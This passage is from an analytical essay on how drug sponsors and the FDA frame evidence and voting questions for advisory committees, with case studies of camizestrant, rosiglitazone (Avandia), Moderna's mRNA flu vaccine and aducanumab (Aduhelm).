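The model also pools speakers from the sponsor and the FDA, so it cannot show which side moved a vote. Canen and Iaryczower compare them only in an appendix, where FDA speakers' messages score as slightly more favourable to approval than other presenters' messages. This is surprising because the agency usually points out weaknesses. One possible explanation is that "FDA" is itself among the terms most strongly associated with yes votes. So is "device", while "cancer" and "microphone" are associated with no. Device panels backed 85 per cent of proposals and the cancer committee 49 per cent, so the scores probably reflect the subject of a meeting as well as the strength of the evidence. Estimating each committee separately reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

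The appendix's one finding about framing is that presenters' answers to questions were less favourable than their prepared talks, by about a fifth of the typical spread in scores. Canen and Iaryczower think this is because presenters have less control over the agenda when members ask the questions. This does not show that framing changes votes, because it compares only what presenters say.

The link between the scores and the votes is weak. An increase of ten units in the log odds, which would take a member from 1 per cent confidence to over 99 per cent, went with a rise of only about 4 to 5 percentage points in the probability of a yes vote. Members may base their votes mostly on the briefing documents and their own expertise, or the word scores may be a poor measure of what they hear.

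Members were also 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes when the sponsor was a larger public company than when it was a small or private one. This difference could reflect better presentations or better trials, since larger companies can pay for both.

### The voting question is a frame too

The sponsor frames the evidence, but the FDA writes the question the committee votes on. A yes vote helps the sponsor if the question is whether to approve a drug and hurts it if the question is whether to wait for another trial, even though both questions may lead to the same decision. Besides the selinexor question, Daval and colleagues found two others that asked whether to delay approval, one for the cancer drug olaparib and one for a new use of pembrolizumab. The committee voted to wait both times. The FDA approved olaparib without the trial results, as it had done with selinexor. It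 waited for the pembrolizumab results, but then approved the new use without asking the committee about them.

Daval and colleagues didn't test whether the wording changed the votes, and Canen and Iaryczower's data can't settle the question. Members were about 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes on safety questions, and 8 points more likely on effectiveness questions, than on questions outside the usual categories. For questions weighing benefits against risks, the difference was 2.5 points in the simplest comparison but 12 after adjusting for differences between committees. Different questions also concern different products, so the wording may explain little of these differences.

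One sign that wording matters is that some members found it hard to vote. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations cancer committee members gave for their votes between January 2008 and October 2022. Of 990 statements, 92 (9.3 per cent) expressed reluctance, hesitation or other difficulty in choosing yes or no.

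The share of votes that were difficult depended on the question. It was about 4 per cent when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug. It was about 5 percentage points higher when the FDA asked whether the drug had a favourable balance of benefit and risk, 11 points higher when it asked whether to require a randomized trial, and 15 points higher when it asked whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. The first two questions look almost interchangeable, and Greenberg and colleagues find it concerning that members had more trouble with one than the other. One member said of a drug, "I think it should be approved", but struggled because the question was whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

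In explaining their votes, members cited an unmet need for treatment in 15 of the 35 difficult votes for approval and 8 of the 46 against. They cited unconvincing post hoc analyses (those chosen after the results were in) in 7 of the difficult votes for approval and 19 of those against. A sponsor that stresses the lack of alternatives may therefore win over some hesitant members, while one that relies on a favourable subgroup may lose them. The numbers are small, and members may not know what decided their votes.

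Greenberg and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone is no reason to abandon yes-or-no votes. That seems right, but their study doesn't test framing. A slanted question could make voting easier by making one answer look obvious. Members also don't always mention their doubts when they explain a vote.

Voting procedure can matter too. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent after members began voting simultaneously.

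### When the sponsor's preferred endpoint did not prevail

The April 2026 meeting on camizestrant is a useful case because AstraZeneca lost the vote despite a strong result on its main endpoint. Its trial, SERENA-6, tested 3,325 patients for ESR1 mutations while they were taking the standard first treatment, an aromatase inhibitor (which blocks oestrogen production) and a CDK4/6 inhibitor. Patients whose mutation appeared before their cancer progressed could enter the second stage, in which 157 switched to camizestrant and 158 stayed on the aromatase inhibitor. Both groups kept taking the CDK4/6 inhibitor.

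The company emphasized the gain in progression-free survival. It also had a favourable result on a secondary endpoint, the time until the cancer progressed a second time (25.7 against 19.1 months).

FDA reviewers accepted that SERENA-6 had met its main endpoint but disputed what this meant for patients. Trials normally start measuring when a patient is first diagnosed with metastatic cancer or when a previous treatment has failed. SERENA-6 started when the mutation appeared, while the existing treatment was still working. It also did not offer camizestrant to the other group once their cancer progressed, and only 13 per cent of them later received any drug of the same type. The trial could show that camizestrant delayed progression, but not that switching early was better than switching at the usual time.

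The two sides also described the survival data differently, though neither said anything false. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.30, so the results were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. AstraZeneca later wrote that overall survival "continued to mature in favor of" camizestrant. Shah, the FDA team leader, called the data immature and said they did not demonstrate a long-term benefit. The FDA does not expect final results until 2028, and even then the trial may be too small to show whether camizestrant extends survival.

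The FDA's question to the committee reflected the agency's own concern by asking whether SERENA-6 had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit". A statistically significant result was therefore not enough for a yes. Shah presented the agency's objections and the question in opening remarks, before the company spoke.

According to the FDA's minutes, the three members who voted yes thought that delaying progression was valuable in itself, partly because it could postpone chemotherapy. Stanley Lipkowitz, one of the six who voted no, told Targeted Oncology (2026) that he "would have voted yes for sure" if there had been a survival benefit. Michael Kelley, who also voted no, objected that the trial had in effect compared early treatment with none, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal*. Neil Vasan, the acting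 chair, who voted yes, replied that the trial could hardly be faulted for not defining a best sequence of treatments, since doctors had not agreed on one.

The vote shows that a committee need not accept a sponsor's choice of endpoint. Framing may still have affected the vote, because the FDA was framing the evidence too. The members may have recognized and discounted the sponsor's framing, or simply adopted the FDA's. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended the meeting and would have voted yes, told McKenzie of BioSpace that the panel "became really fixated" on survival, even though both sides had explained that the trial was not large enough to detect a difference.

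In February 2021 the FDA asked AstraZeneca to justify the early-switch strategy, and in November 2024 it rejected the second-progression endpoint for this trial design. Years of notice did not help the company, although sponsors complain that they learn the committee's main issues too late.

In the afternoon, the committee considered another AstraZeneca drug, capivasertib for prostate cancer, and the case for it also rested on delayed progression. This time the FDA asked whether the benefit of adding the drug outweighed the risk, and members voted 7 to 1 in favour, with one abstention. The second question may have been easier to answer with a yes, because members could weigh a benefit without having to decide whether the trial had demonstrated one. But the drugs and trials also differed, and only four of the nine voters sat in both sessions.

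AstraZeneca later framed the vote itself. In *US FDA decision date on camizestrant extended* (2026), the company wrote that the committee "did not reach a majority vote in favour", which is true but would also be true of a tie. The FDA asked for further analyses and postponed its decision, and European advisers recommended approval based on the same trial.

The committee's rejection of the sponsor's case delayed the drug, but the FDA eventually granted it accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on an early measure of benefit. This was apparently the approval for a new breast cancer treatment that the FDA (2026) announced on 4 September.

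### An experiment that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of the sponsor's document, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the evidence the same. This would be hard to do with real committees, but they could recruit former members and specialists eligible to serve for mock panels. Companies already rehearse in front of mock panels, so the format is familiar.

Some participants would read the sponsor's document as submitted. Others would read a neutral version of the same results, with endpoints in protocol order and both relative and absolute figures for benefits and harms. Half of each group would also get the FDA's document, to show whether the agency's criticism offsets the sponsor's framing. Researchers could also randomize the voting question, for instance by asking some people whether to approve the drug and others whether its benefits outweigh its risks. That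 would test whether the wording of the question affects votes, which Daval and colleagues left open.

Participants should vote once after reading the document and again after questioning presenters and discussing the evidence. The first vote would measure the document's effect, and the second would show whether the meeting corrects that effect. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift in yes votes from 50 to 65 per cent after reading, the researchers would need about 170 people for each version of the document. The second vote is harder to study because panel members influence one another. If panels had ten members whose votes had a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would need about 60 panels per version. Having each panel consider several drugs would reduce the number of people needed.

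The researchers should choose older products whose benefits and harms are now clear, and disguise the products' names. A sponsor's document could change votes simply because it explains the evidence well, so the researchers need to know whether it moves votes towards the right answer or away from it.

The FDA could also run a trial in its own meetings by randomly choosing which applications get a combined briefing document. But it has used that format so rarely that a useful answer would take decades.

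## What can a sponsor leave out, and who finds it?

A sponsor can leave an awkward result out of its briefing document, and committee members will seldom notice, because they read mostly totals, averages and graphs. The FDA's reviewers get more detail. A drug application must include the data on each patient in the main trials, along with the case report forms (the files that trial staff keep on each participant) for everyone who died or dropped out because of a side effect. Reviewers can ask for more forms, rerun the sponsor's analysis and try different analyses, and the agency can send inspectors to compare the forms with hospital records.

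When a trial reports 60 heart attacks, somebody had to decide which patients with chest pain had really had one. A committee member sees the total, but a reviewer can open the files and check whether borderline cases were judged differently in the drug and comparison groups. The reviewer can also see when staff last examined each patient. If people left the trial soon after they began to feel ill, the summary may count them as healthy up to the day they left. If the sponsor gave six-month results from a year-long trial, the reviewer can work out the results for the whole year.

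The FDA's reviewers did this kind of work on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. They disagreed about their findings, and the agency later reversed much of its action on the drug.

### The first warning about Avandia

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The trials were too short to show what it did to the heart, although heart disease is a leading cause of death in people with diabetes.

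In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, which pooled 42 trials, many of them unpublished. They found the unpublished trials through a public register of results that GSK had set up after New York State sued it over another drug. The odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatments (odds ratio 1.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98).

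The result was based on 158 heart attacks, and the lower end of the confidence interval was close to no effect. Nissen and Wolski had only the totals for each trial, so they could not tell when each heart attack had happened or confirm the diagnosis. They acknowledged this weakness.

GSK did have the patient-level data. In 2006 it gave the FDA a pooled analysis of 42 of its own trials, a set that only partly overlapped with Nissen and Wolski's. In that analysis, heart attacks and other signs of a poor blood supply to the heart were 31 per cent more frequent on rosiglitazone. FDA statisticians analysed the same data and estimated that the odds were about 40 per cent higher. GSK and the FDA had therefore found the warning sign before the outsiders did, but the committee did not meet until July 2007, two months after Nissen and Wolski made the problem public.

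GSK argued at that meeting that the pooled trials were short and that in GSK's own larger, longer trials, rosiglitazone had caused no more heart problems than older diabetes drugs. David Graham, of the FDA's drug safety office, wanted the drug off the market, while others at the agency thought the evidence was too weak for that. Members voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of heart problems, then 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. The FDA put a prominent warning on the label that November.

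| Committee meeting | How members voted | What the FDA did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 20 to 3 that the drug raised heart risk; 22 to 1 to keep it on sale | Added a boxed warning |
| July 2010 | 12 to withdraw it, 10 to restrict it and strengthen warnings, 7 for stronger warnings alone, 3 for no change, 1 abstained | Restricted it to a small group of patients |
| June 2013 | 13 to loosen the restrictions, 7 to lift them, 5 to keep them, 1 to withdraw the drug | Replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers |

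### How RECORD counted heart attacks

By 2010 GSK could cite its own large trial, RECORD. European regulators had asked for it when they approved rosiglitazone in 2000, according to *Rosiglitazone* (2010), an investigation in the BMJ. RECORD followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Half took rosiglitazone with one older diabetes drug, and the other half took two older drugs. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy for type 2 diabetes* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported that 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on the other drugs died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital for them.

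Heart attacks alone were less reassuring, with 64 on rosiglitazone and 56 in the other group, though chance could easily produce that gap. But about 16 more heart attacks among the 2,220 patients on rosiglitazone, with none added in the other group, would have made the increase statistically significant. With a margin this small, the result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a heart attack.

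In RECORD, patients and their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. A panel without that information decided whether each reported event counted, but it relied on doctors at the trial sites to report the events. A doctor who trusted rosiglitazone might attribute an ambiguous episode to something else, and the panel would never hear of it.

Thomas Marciniak, who led a medical team in the FDA's heart and kidney division, reviewed 549 case report forms from 56 trial sites for missing events, missing information and rulings he disagreed with. The problems he found favoured rosiglitazone by four to one, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*, and he told the 2010 committee that it could not rely on the trial for evidence of safety.

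The direction of the errors is more troubling than their number, since careless record-keeping alone should produce mistakes on both sides about equally. But Marciniak read the forms of only about one patient in eight, and the ratio may not hold for the rest. His colleague Ellis Unger took a more favourable view of the trial. *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010), an article in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that their dispute came partly from different ideas of how far agency reviewers should go in analysing data. Reviewers who reclassify events also make judgements, and colleagues can question those judgements just as they can question the sponsor's.

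The committee also had evidence from outside RECORD. Nissen and Wolski had updated their analysis to 56 trials and found a smaller increase in the odds of a heart attack, 28 per cent. Graham and his colleagues had compared older Americans taking rosiglitazone with others taking pioglitazone, the only competing drug in its class. They found more strokes and deaths among those taking rosiglitazone but no clear difference in heart attacks. Their study was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

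The evidence was mixed, and the members split. Twelve of the 33 voted for withdrawal, a figure also reported in Citeline's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*, and no option won a majority. In September 2010 the FDA kept the drug on sale but limited it to patients already taking it and to those whose diabetes other drugs could not control and who could not take pioglitazone for medical reasons.

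### The second count

The FDA also told GSK to commission an independent group to judge RECORD's events again. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did this and got similar results. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports a hazard ratio of 0.95 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.93 in the first count. Both figures slightly favour rosiglitazone, but their confidence intervals ran from a clear benefit to a moderate harm. The new count found slightly more heart attacks on the drug and slightly fewer strokes and deaths. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, noted that none of these differences was significant.

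Most FDA reviewers accepted the second count. One of them, Preston Dunnmon, called it "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive" and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. His conclusion did not account for the effect of patients and doctors knowing which treatment was being given. Marciniak still disagreed, and he was the one big exception in the 538-page briefing document described in NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013).

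In NEJM (2013), Nissen objected that Duke could rule only on the files GSK gave it, and GSK had pending lawsuits that gave it a reason to choose those files carefully. The FDA could not have re-adjudicated the trial itself. Bob Temple, a senior FDA official, told the 2013 committee that the agency held only part of the information it would have needed (Pink Sheet, *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA’s Abilities, Agency Officials Say*, 2013).

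Duke's result and Marciniak's complaint are partly compatible. Duke's experts may have fairly judged every event that reached them, while trial doctors had failed to record others years earlier. If so, no later panel could have found the missing events. Deaths are harder to overlook than ambiguous chest pain, so the slightly lower death rate on rosiglitazone is the strongest point in the drug's favour.

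The mortality figures persuaded the 2013 committee that the FDA could relax the restrictions, but the members remained uncertain about the risk to the heart. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* reported that they seemed to want a randomized trial showing harm before the FDA removed a diabetes drug from the market. That standard is demanding for a drug whose largest safety trial had this many problems.

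The FDA then replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers. According to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*, the FDA reviewers who took part in the meeting had favoured dropping the whole programme in an agency poll, but the heads of three FDA offices chose the more cautious option. The agency lifted the remaining requirements in 2015.

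The FDA may have been too slow in 2007 and too strict in 2010. It is also possible that the drug causes some heart attacks that RECORD was too flawed to detect. The second count removed one reason to distrust RECORD but did not show that the drug was safe.

### Moderna's flu vaccine

Unlike rosiglitazone, which reached its committees after years on the market, Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva, was a new product when the FDA's vaccine committee considered it in June 2026. It is for people aged 50 and over and uses messenger RNA (genetic instructions from which the body makes a viral protein). According to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*, the FDA had at first refused to review the vaccine because, as Vinay Prasad wrote to Moderna in February, the control group in the main trial "does not reflect the best-available standard of care". The FDA reversed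 itself within about two weeks.

The main trial randomly assigned 40,805 people to mFlusiva or a standard-dose flu vaccine. But US health authorities prefer stronger vaccines, such as high-dose ones, for people 65 and over. Moderna so asked for ordinary approval at ages 50 to 64, based on flu cases prevented, and accelerated approval from 65, based on antibody levels in a separate trial against a high-dose vaccine. In its briefing document, the FDA (2026) found no major deficiencies in the evidence of effectiveness but listed limits on what committee members could conclude from it.

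| Result in the vaccine's favour | Limit that FDA reviewers set beside it |
|---|---|
| 411 flu cases against 557 with the standard-dose vaccine, a reduction of 26.6 per cent | One flu season only, and the wrong comparison for most people over 65 |
| A similar reduction for influenza B | Only 60 cases, so the true figure could lie anywhere from 57.5 per cent fewer cases to 18.5 per cent more |
| Higher antibody levels than the high-dose vaccine in people of 65 and over | Nobody has established what antibody level protects against flu after this vaccine, and the laboratory test may favour mFlusiva |
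| Benefit in people with and without high-risk conditions | Trial participants were healthier than the people who would get the vaccine, and the benefit was smaller in the high-risk group (22.3 against 32.1 per cent) |

Members could hardly have found the problem with the laboratory test, which measures how well a person's antibodies block a flu virus. Moderna used only viruses grown in animal cells and matched to the strains in its own vaccine. The rival high-dose vaccine is grown in eggs, where the virus picks up small changes, so the antibodies it produces may fit the test virus less well. The test may therefore have made that vaccine look weaker than it is, especially against the H3N2 strain. The FDA was still working out by how much when the committee met. The choice was defensible because cell-grown viruses usually resemble those in circulation more closely, but it also happened to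 suit the sponsor.

The antibody trial had also tested a four-strain version of the vaccine, while Moderna wanted to sell a three-strain one. The company linked the two by comparing people from different trials in different seasons. The FDA accepted this, because the three-strain version had, if anything, produced the stronger response.

The reviewers examined deaths most closely. Across four trials with about 72,000 participants, 102 people died in the mFlusiva groups and 97 in the comparison groups. But trial doctors recorded 23 deaths of unspecified cause after mFlusiva and only nine after the other vaccines. The reviewers found that few of these people had died within 28 days of vaccination (three after mFlusiva, two after the other vaccines), that the later deaths did not cluster, and that nearly all the people already had several serious conditions. They concluded that the vaccine was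 unlikely to be the cause.

Without the unspecified deaths, 79 people died in the mFlusiva groups and 88 in the others, so the difference seems to lie more in how doctors recorded causes than in how many people died. Autopsies might have settled this, but nobody performed any on the people who had received mFlusiva.

A regulator's summary can also leave out information. A 76-year-old woman with heart disease died two days after her injection, and the trial doctor attributed her death to the vaccine because of the timing. In the briefing document, the reviewers considered her heart disease the more plausible cause but could not fully rule out a contribution from inflammation after the injection. *FDA Review of Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of mFlusiva (mRNA-1010)* (Raval and Brennan, 2026), the slide deck for the committee, included the point about her heart disease but left out the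 possible contribution from inflammation.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the briefing document. BioSpace described the agency's view as largely positive, while Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, wrote that FDA scientists were sceptical about the evidence of benefit. Both descriptions are fair. The FDA adapted its main tables of results from Moderna's own study report, so what it added there was mainly a judgement about how much those results show.

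The committee voted 9 to 0 for each age group that the benefits outweighed the risks (Moderna, 2026). One member, Hayley Gans of Stanford, explained her vote partly by what the technology could do for future vaccines, a benefit the trials did not measure. Members could believe every one of the limits and still prefer to have the vaccine, so the unanimous vote does not mean they ignored them. On 5 August the FDA granted ordinary approval for ages 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for ages 65 and over, and required a further study in the older group, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026).

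### What reanalysis cannot find

Reviewers can correct a count, restore patients whom an analysis dropped and test whether a result holds under a different method, but only with data that the sponsor hands over. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. According to the US Department of Justice, the company had left out data from some studies it ran after approval, and from two it had undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. Public registers help reviewers learn that a study exists, and Nissen and Wolski's work shows that outsiders can use a register without any patient-level data.

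Reviewers also can't find events that nobody recorded or results from trials that nobody ran. The clearest test of rosiglitazone would have been a large trial against pioglitazone in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. GSK included this comparison in a trial called TIDE, but the FDA halted it in 2010 over safety concerns, after it had enrolled 1,332 of a planned 16,000 patients. Halting it was a reasonable way to protect the participants, but it left the comparison unresolved.

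Reviewers noticed before approval that no trial had counted flu cases in older people given mFlusiva and those given a high-dose vaccine, so they could not calculate how well mFlusiva prevents flu by comparison. Moderna has proposed a trial in which vaccine clinics would switch each week between mFlusiva and one of the preferred vaccines for about 800,000 people aged 65 and over. It would run through the winters of 2027–28 and 2028–29, so older Americans could be getting mFlusiva for three flu seasons before the trial ends.

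## What happens when the regulator's review is not independent of the presenter?

Committee members can test a sponsor's case more easily if FDA reviewers have already examined it independently. With Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, senior FDA officials spent a year analysing the data with the company and then co-wrote the committee's briefing document with it. The committee rejected the case anyway, and the FDA approved the drug on grounds the members had not considered.

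### Two identical trials with different results

Aduhelm is the brand name of aducanumab, an antibody that removes plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. The plaques are a defining feature of Alzheimer's, but nobody had shown that removing them slows the loss of memory and independence. Biogen tested whether it does in two trials of the same design, EMERGE (Study 302 in FDA documents) and ENGAGE (Study 301). Together they enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's, who received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks.

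According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024), Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim futility analysis, which estimates whether a trial can still succeed, predicted failure. The analysis assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and that its effect stayed constant over time. But Biogen had raised the dose partway through for carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on the drug more likely, so later patients received more of the drug. Six months after stopping the trials, the company announced that the prediction had been wrong and that EMERGE had succeeded.

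The main endpoint was the sum of a clinician's ratings of the patient, each from 0 to 3, in six areas such as memory and personal care. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

| Change in score at 18 months | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.26 points less worsening | 0.18 points less worsening |
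| High dose compared with placebo | 0.39 points less worsening (22 per cent) | 0.03 points more worsening |

Only the high-dose result in EMERGE was statistically significant. In ENGAGE, the low dose did slightly better than the high dose, the opposite of the pattern expected from an effective drug.

Even the EMERGE benefit was small. Heidebrink and Paulson point out that 0.39 is less than half a point, the smallest possible change in one patient's score. An average can hide larger gains for some people, so this does not make the benefit trivial. Scans also showed brain swelling in 35 per cent of high-dose patients, and about a quarter of those had symptoms, most often headaches.

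### A year of joint analysis

Two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the findings with Billy Dunn at a conference. Dunn ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, which would review any application, and he suggested a formal meeting. On 14 June 2019 the two sides agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

Most of what is public about this collaboration comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees after an 18-month investigation. The staff worked for two Democratic chairs who had announced the inquiry over concerns about the approval and the price. But some of their strongest evidence is an internal FDA review from May 2021, which the agency had not released.

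The investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020. At least 66 of these had no official record. Biogen kept the minutes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA, although FDA guidance makes the agency's own staff responsible for the minutes of formal meetings. Neither the agency nor the investigators could establish the full number of contacts.

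FDA statisticians belonged to the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard of substantial evidence. The group stopped inviting the statisticians around October, after they had raised their concerns.

The FDA argues that it has to talk to companies, particularly about a disease with so few treatments. The internal review found the contacts unusually extensive but appropriate, and cited Dunn's impression that EMERGE might be "a home run". When the congressional findings came out, the agency told Fortune (2022) that frequent contact gives it the information it needs to make decisions, and Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

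The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees replied that Dunn's impression could not justify the collaboration, because the FDA had agreed to it before anyone had done the analyses needed to understand the results. The FDA's defence is reasonable about the number of contacts, since a trial that stops early leaves messy data that the agency benefits from understanding. But the defence does not explain why the people who doubted the results dropped out of the discussions while those who found them promising continued.

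### The joint briefing document

Before Aduhelm, only the FDA's cancer office had written briefing documents jointly with sponsors. It had done so nine times, after first settling the agency's own position. Dunn's office started drafting with Biogen while his reviewers and the statisticians still disagreed. The statisticians first saw a draft at least a month into the work, two to three days before their comments were due. Dunn decided in October 2020 that resolving the dispute would mean delaying the committee meeting. He recalled discussing it with the head of the statistics division shortly before the document was due, but the division head did not recall the meeting.

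Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's replies to its arguments. On 9 October the FDA asked the company to move a paragraph written by agency staff from the FDA's section to Biogen's, and the final document shows the change. Committee members who read that passage would have taken it for the company's view.

The internal review concluded that the document had given the statisticians' doubts too little weight and had leaned towards approval. It recommended using joint documents only when the whole agency agrees about the data. That would have ruled out the Aduhelm document, but reviewers who have worked closely with a sponsor may all agree because of that work. The FDA's later rules for cancer drugs address this problem by having the two sides write separately and exchange no drafts.

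The members could see the disagreement because the document's appendices included both the clinical and the statistical review. The clinical reviewers called the EMERGE results "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures. In the statistical review, Tristan Massie described ENGAGE as a sound trial that directly contradicted EMERGE. He said there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

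### Four questions about one trial

The committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions from the FDA, to which members could answer yes, no or uncertain. The table shortens the questions from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The tallies come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

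| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed "without regard for" ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of Alzheimer's? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses, PRIME and the biological effect, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

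The questions favoured the sponsor's case. The introduction included a reminder that one large trial can sometimes replace the usual two. For the first vote, members were told to ignore the failed trial. For the last, they were asked to decide "in light of the understanding provided by" the exploratory analyses, which presupposed that those analyses had explained the failure. This made the last question leading, contrary to the FDA's own guidance on voting questions.

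### Why the committee resisted

Although the sponsor and the regulator largely agreed, and members had a shared document and favourable questions, no member voted yes on the question that mattered most for approval. There were probably several reasons.

The conflict between the trials was impossible to hide. They had the same design but gave different results, and the explanations for the difference came from analyses that Biogen and the FDA had chosen after seeing those results. Four of the members who voted no said they could not ignore ENGAGE, and a non-voting member agreed.

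The statistical review, included as an appendix, also gave members arguments to check against the clinical review, and some quoted it when explaining their votes. Without it, they would have had to find the weaknesses themselves in a few weeks. Its influence is the main reason to doubt that outside experts would resist every joint presentation as firmly as they did this one.

Members accused the FDA of bias in how it had presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020), and some objected to what they saw as an overly collegial relationship with Biogen, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Members expect the FDA to challenge a company's case for its product, so the agency's support may have counted against the drug.

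### The case for the clinical review

Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of the FDA's clinical reviewers in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*. They work for Pentara, a private company, and had written to the committee and the FDA about the drug, so they already had a position. They worked from the published documents, without access to patient-level data.

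Dickson and colleagues' best point concerns the order of the statistical tests. To limit chance findings, researchers fix a sequence of tests in advance and stop when one fails. Massie treated the three secondary endpoints in EMERGE as not significant because the low dose had failed on the main endpoint. But under the plan the FDA had approved before the trials, a failure of the low dose did not stop the tests of the high dose. The high dose passed all of them, with P values of 0.0493, 0.0097 and 0.0006. If Dickson and colleagues have read the plan correctly, the statistical review that the committee relied on contained a mistake.

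They also combined the main and secondary endpoints into one test:

Z = z̄ / √((1 + ρ(k − 1)) / k)

Here z̄ is the average strength of the individual results, k is the number of results and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. Four endpoints that measure nearly the same thing add little to one another, so a higher ρ gives a weaker combined result. With ρ at 0.3, the test gives a 30 per cent slowing of decline in EMERGE (P = 0.0001), a 9 per cent slowing in ENGAGE (P = 0.28) and a 20 per cent slowing across both trials (P = 0.0003).

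The choice of 0.3 is generous, since Dickson and colleagues put the usual correlation in similar studies at about 0.5. With 0.3, the formula gives a P value of about 0.0009 for EMERGE, which is weaker but still strong. The combined result for the two trials is less informative than it looks. Even if ENGAGE had found no effect, the same test would have given a P value of about 0.007 for both trials together because of EMERGE alone. The test can show that the drug probably had an effect in at least one trial, but not that the trials agree.

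Massie had also worried that patients and doctors could tell from brain swelling who was getting the drug, which might have biased their answers. Dickson and colleagues reply that the clinicians who scored patients did not know about the swelling, and that 10 per cent of EMERGE's placebo group had similar scan findings. They add that the apparent benefit grows from 22 to 33 per cent when scores recorded after the scan findings appeared are excluded. This last argument is weak because the exclusion removes more than 40 per cent of the final scores in the high-dose group and 12 per cent in the placebo group. Patients with ApoE4 are also more likely to be excluded, so the two groups are no longer alike.

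Dickson and colleagues defend the clinical review only in part. They think the clinical reviewers went too far in saying that ENGAGE did not meaningfully detract from EMERGE, because the exploratory analyses explained less than half of the difference between the trials. About 1 per cent of patients, whose disease progressed unusually fast, accounted for a quarter of the difference, and differences in dose accounted for a small part. The committee's central objection therefore still holds even in the account most favourable to the clinical reviewers. It seems fair to conclude that the clinical review was defensible on several technical points, and that it was still unclear whether the drug worked.

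### Approval on a ground the committee had not considered

For nine months the FDA considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior experts responded unfavourably to the idea. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, based on the removal of plaques. It granted that approval on 7 June.

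Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug centre, backed the decision at a meeting on 26 April, as did Richard Pazdur of the oncology centre and Peter Marks, who ran the centre for biological products. The head of the biostatistics office dissented and said the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.

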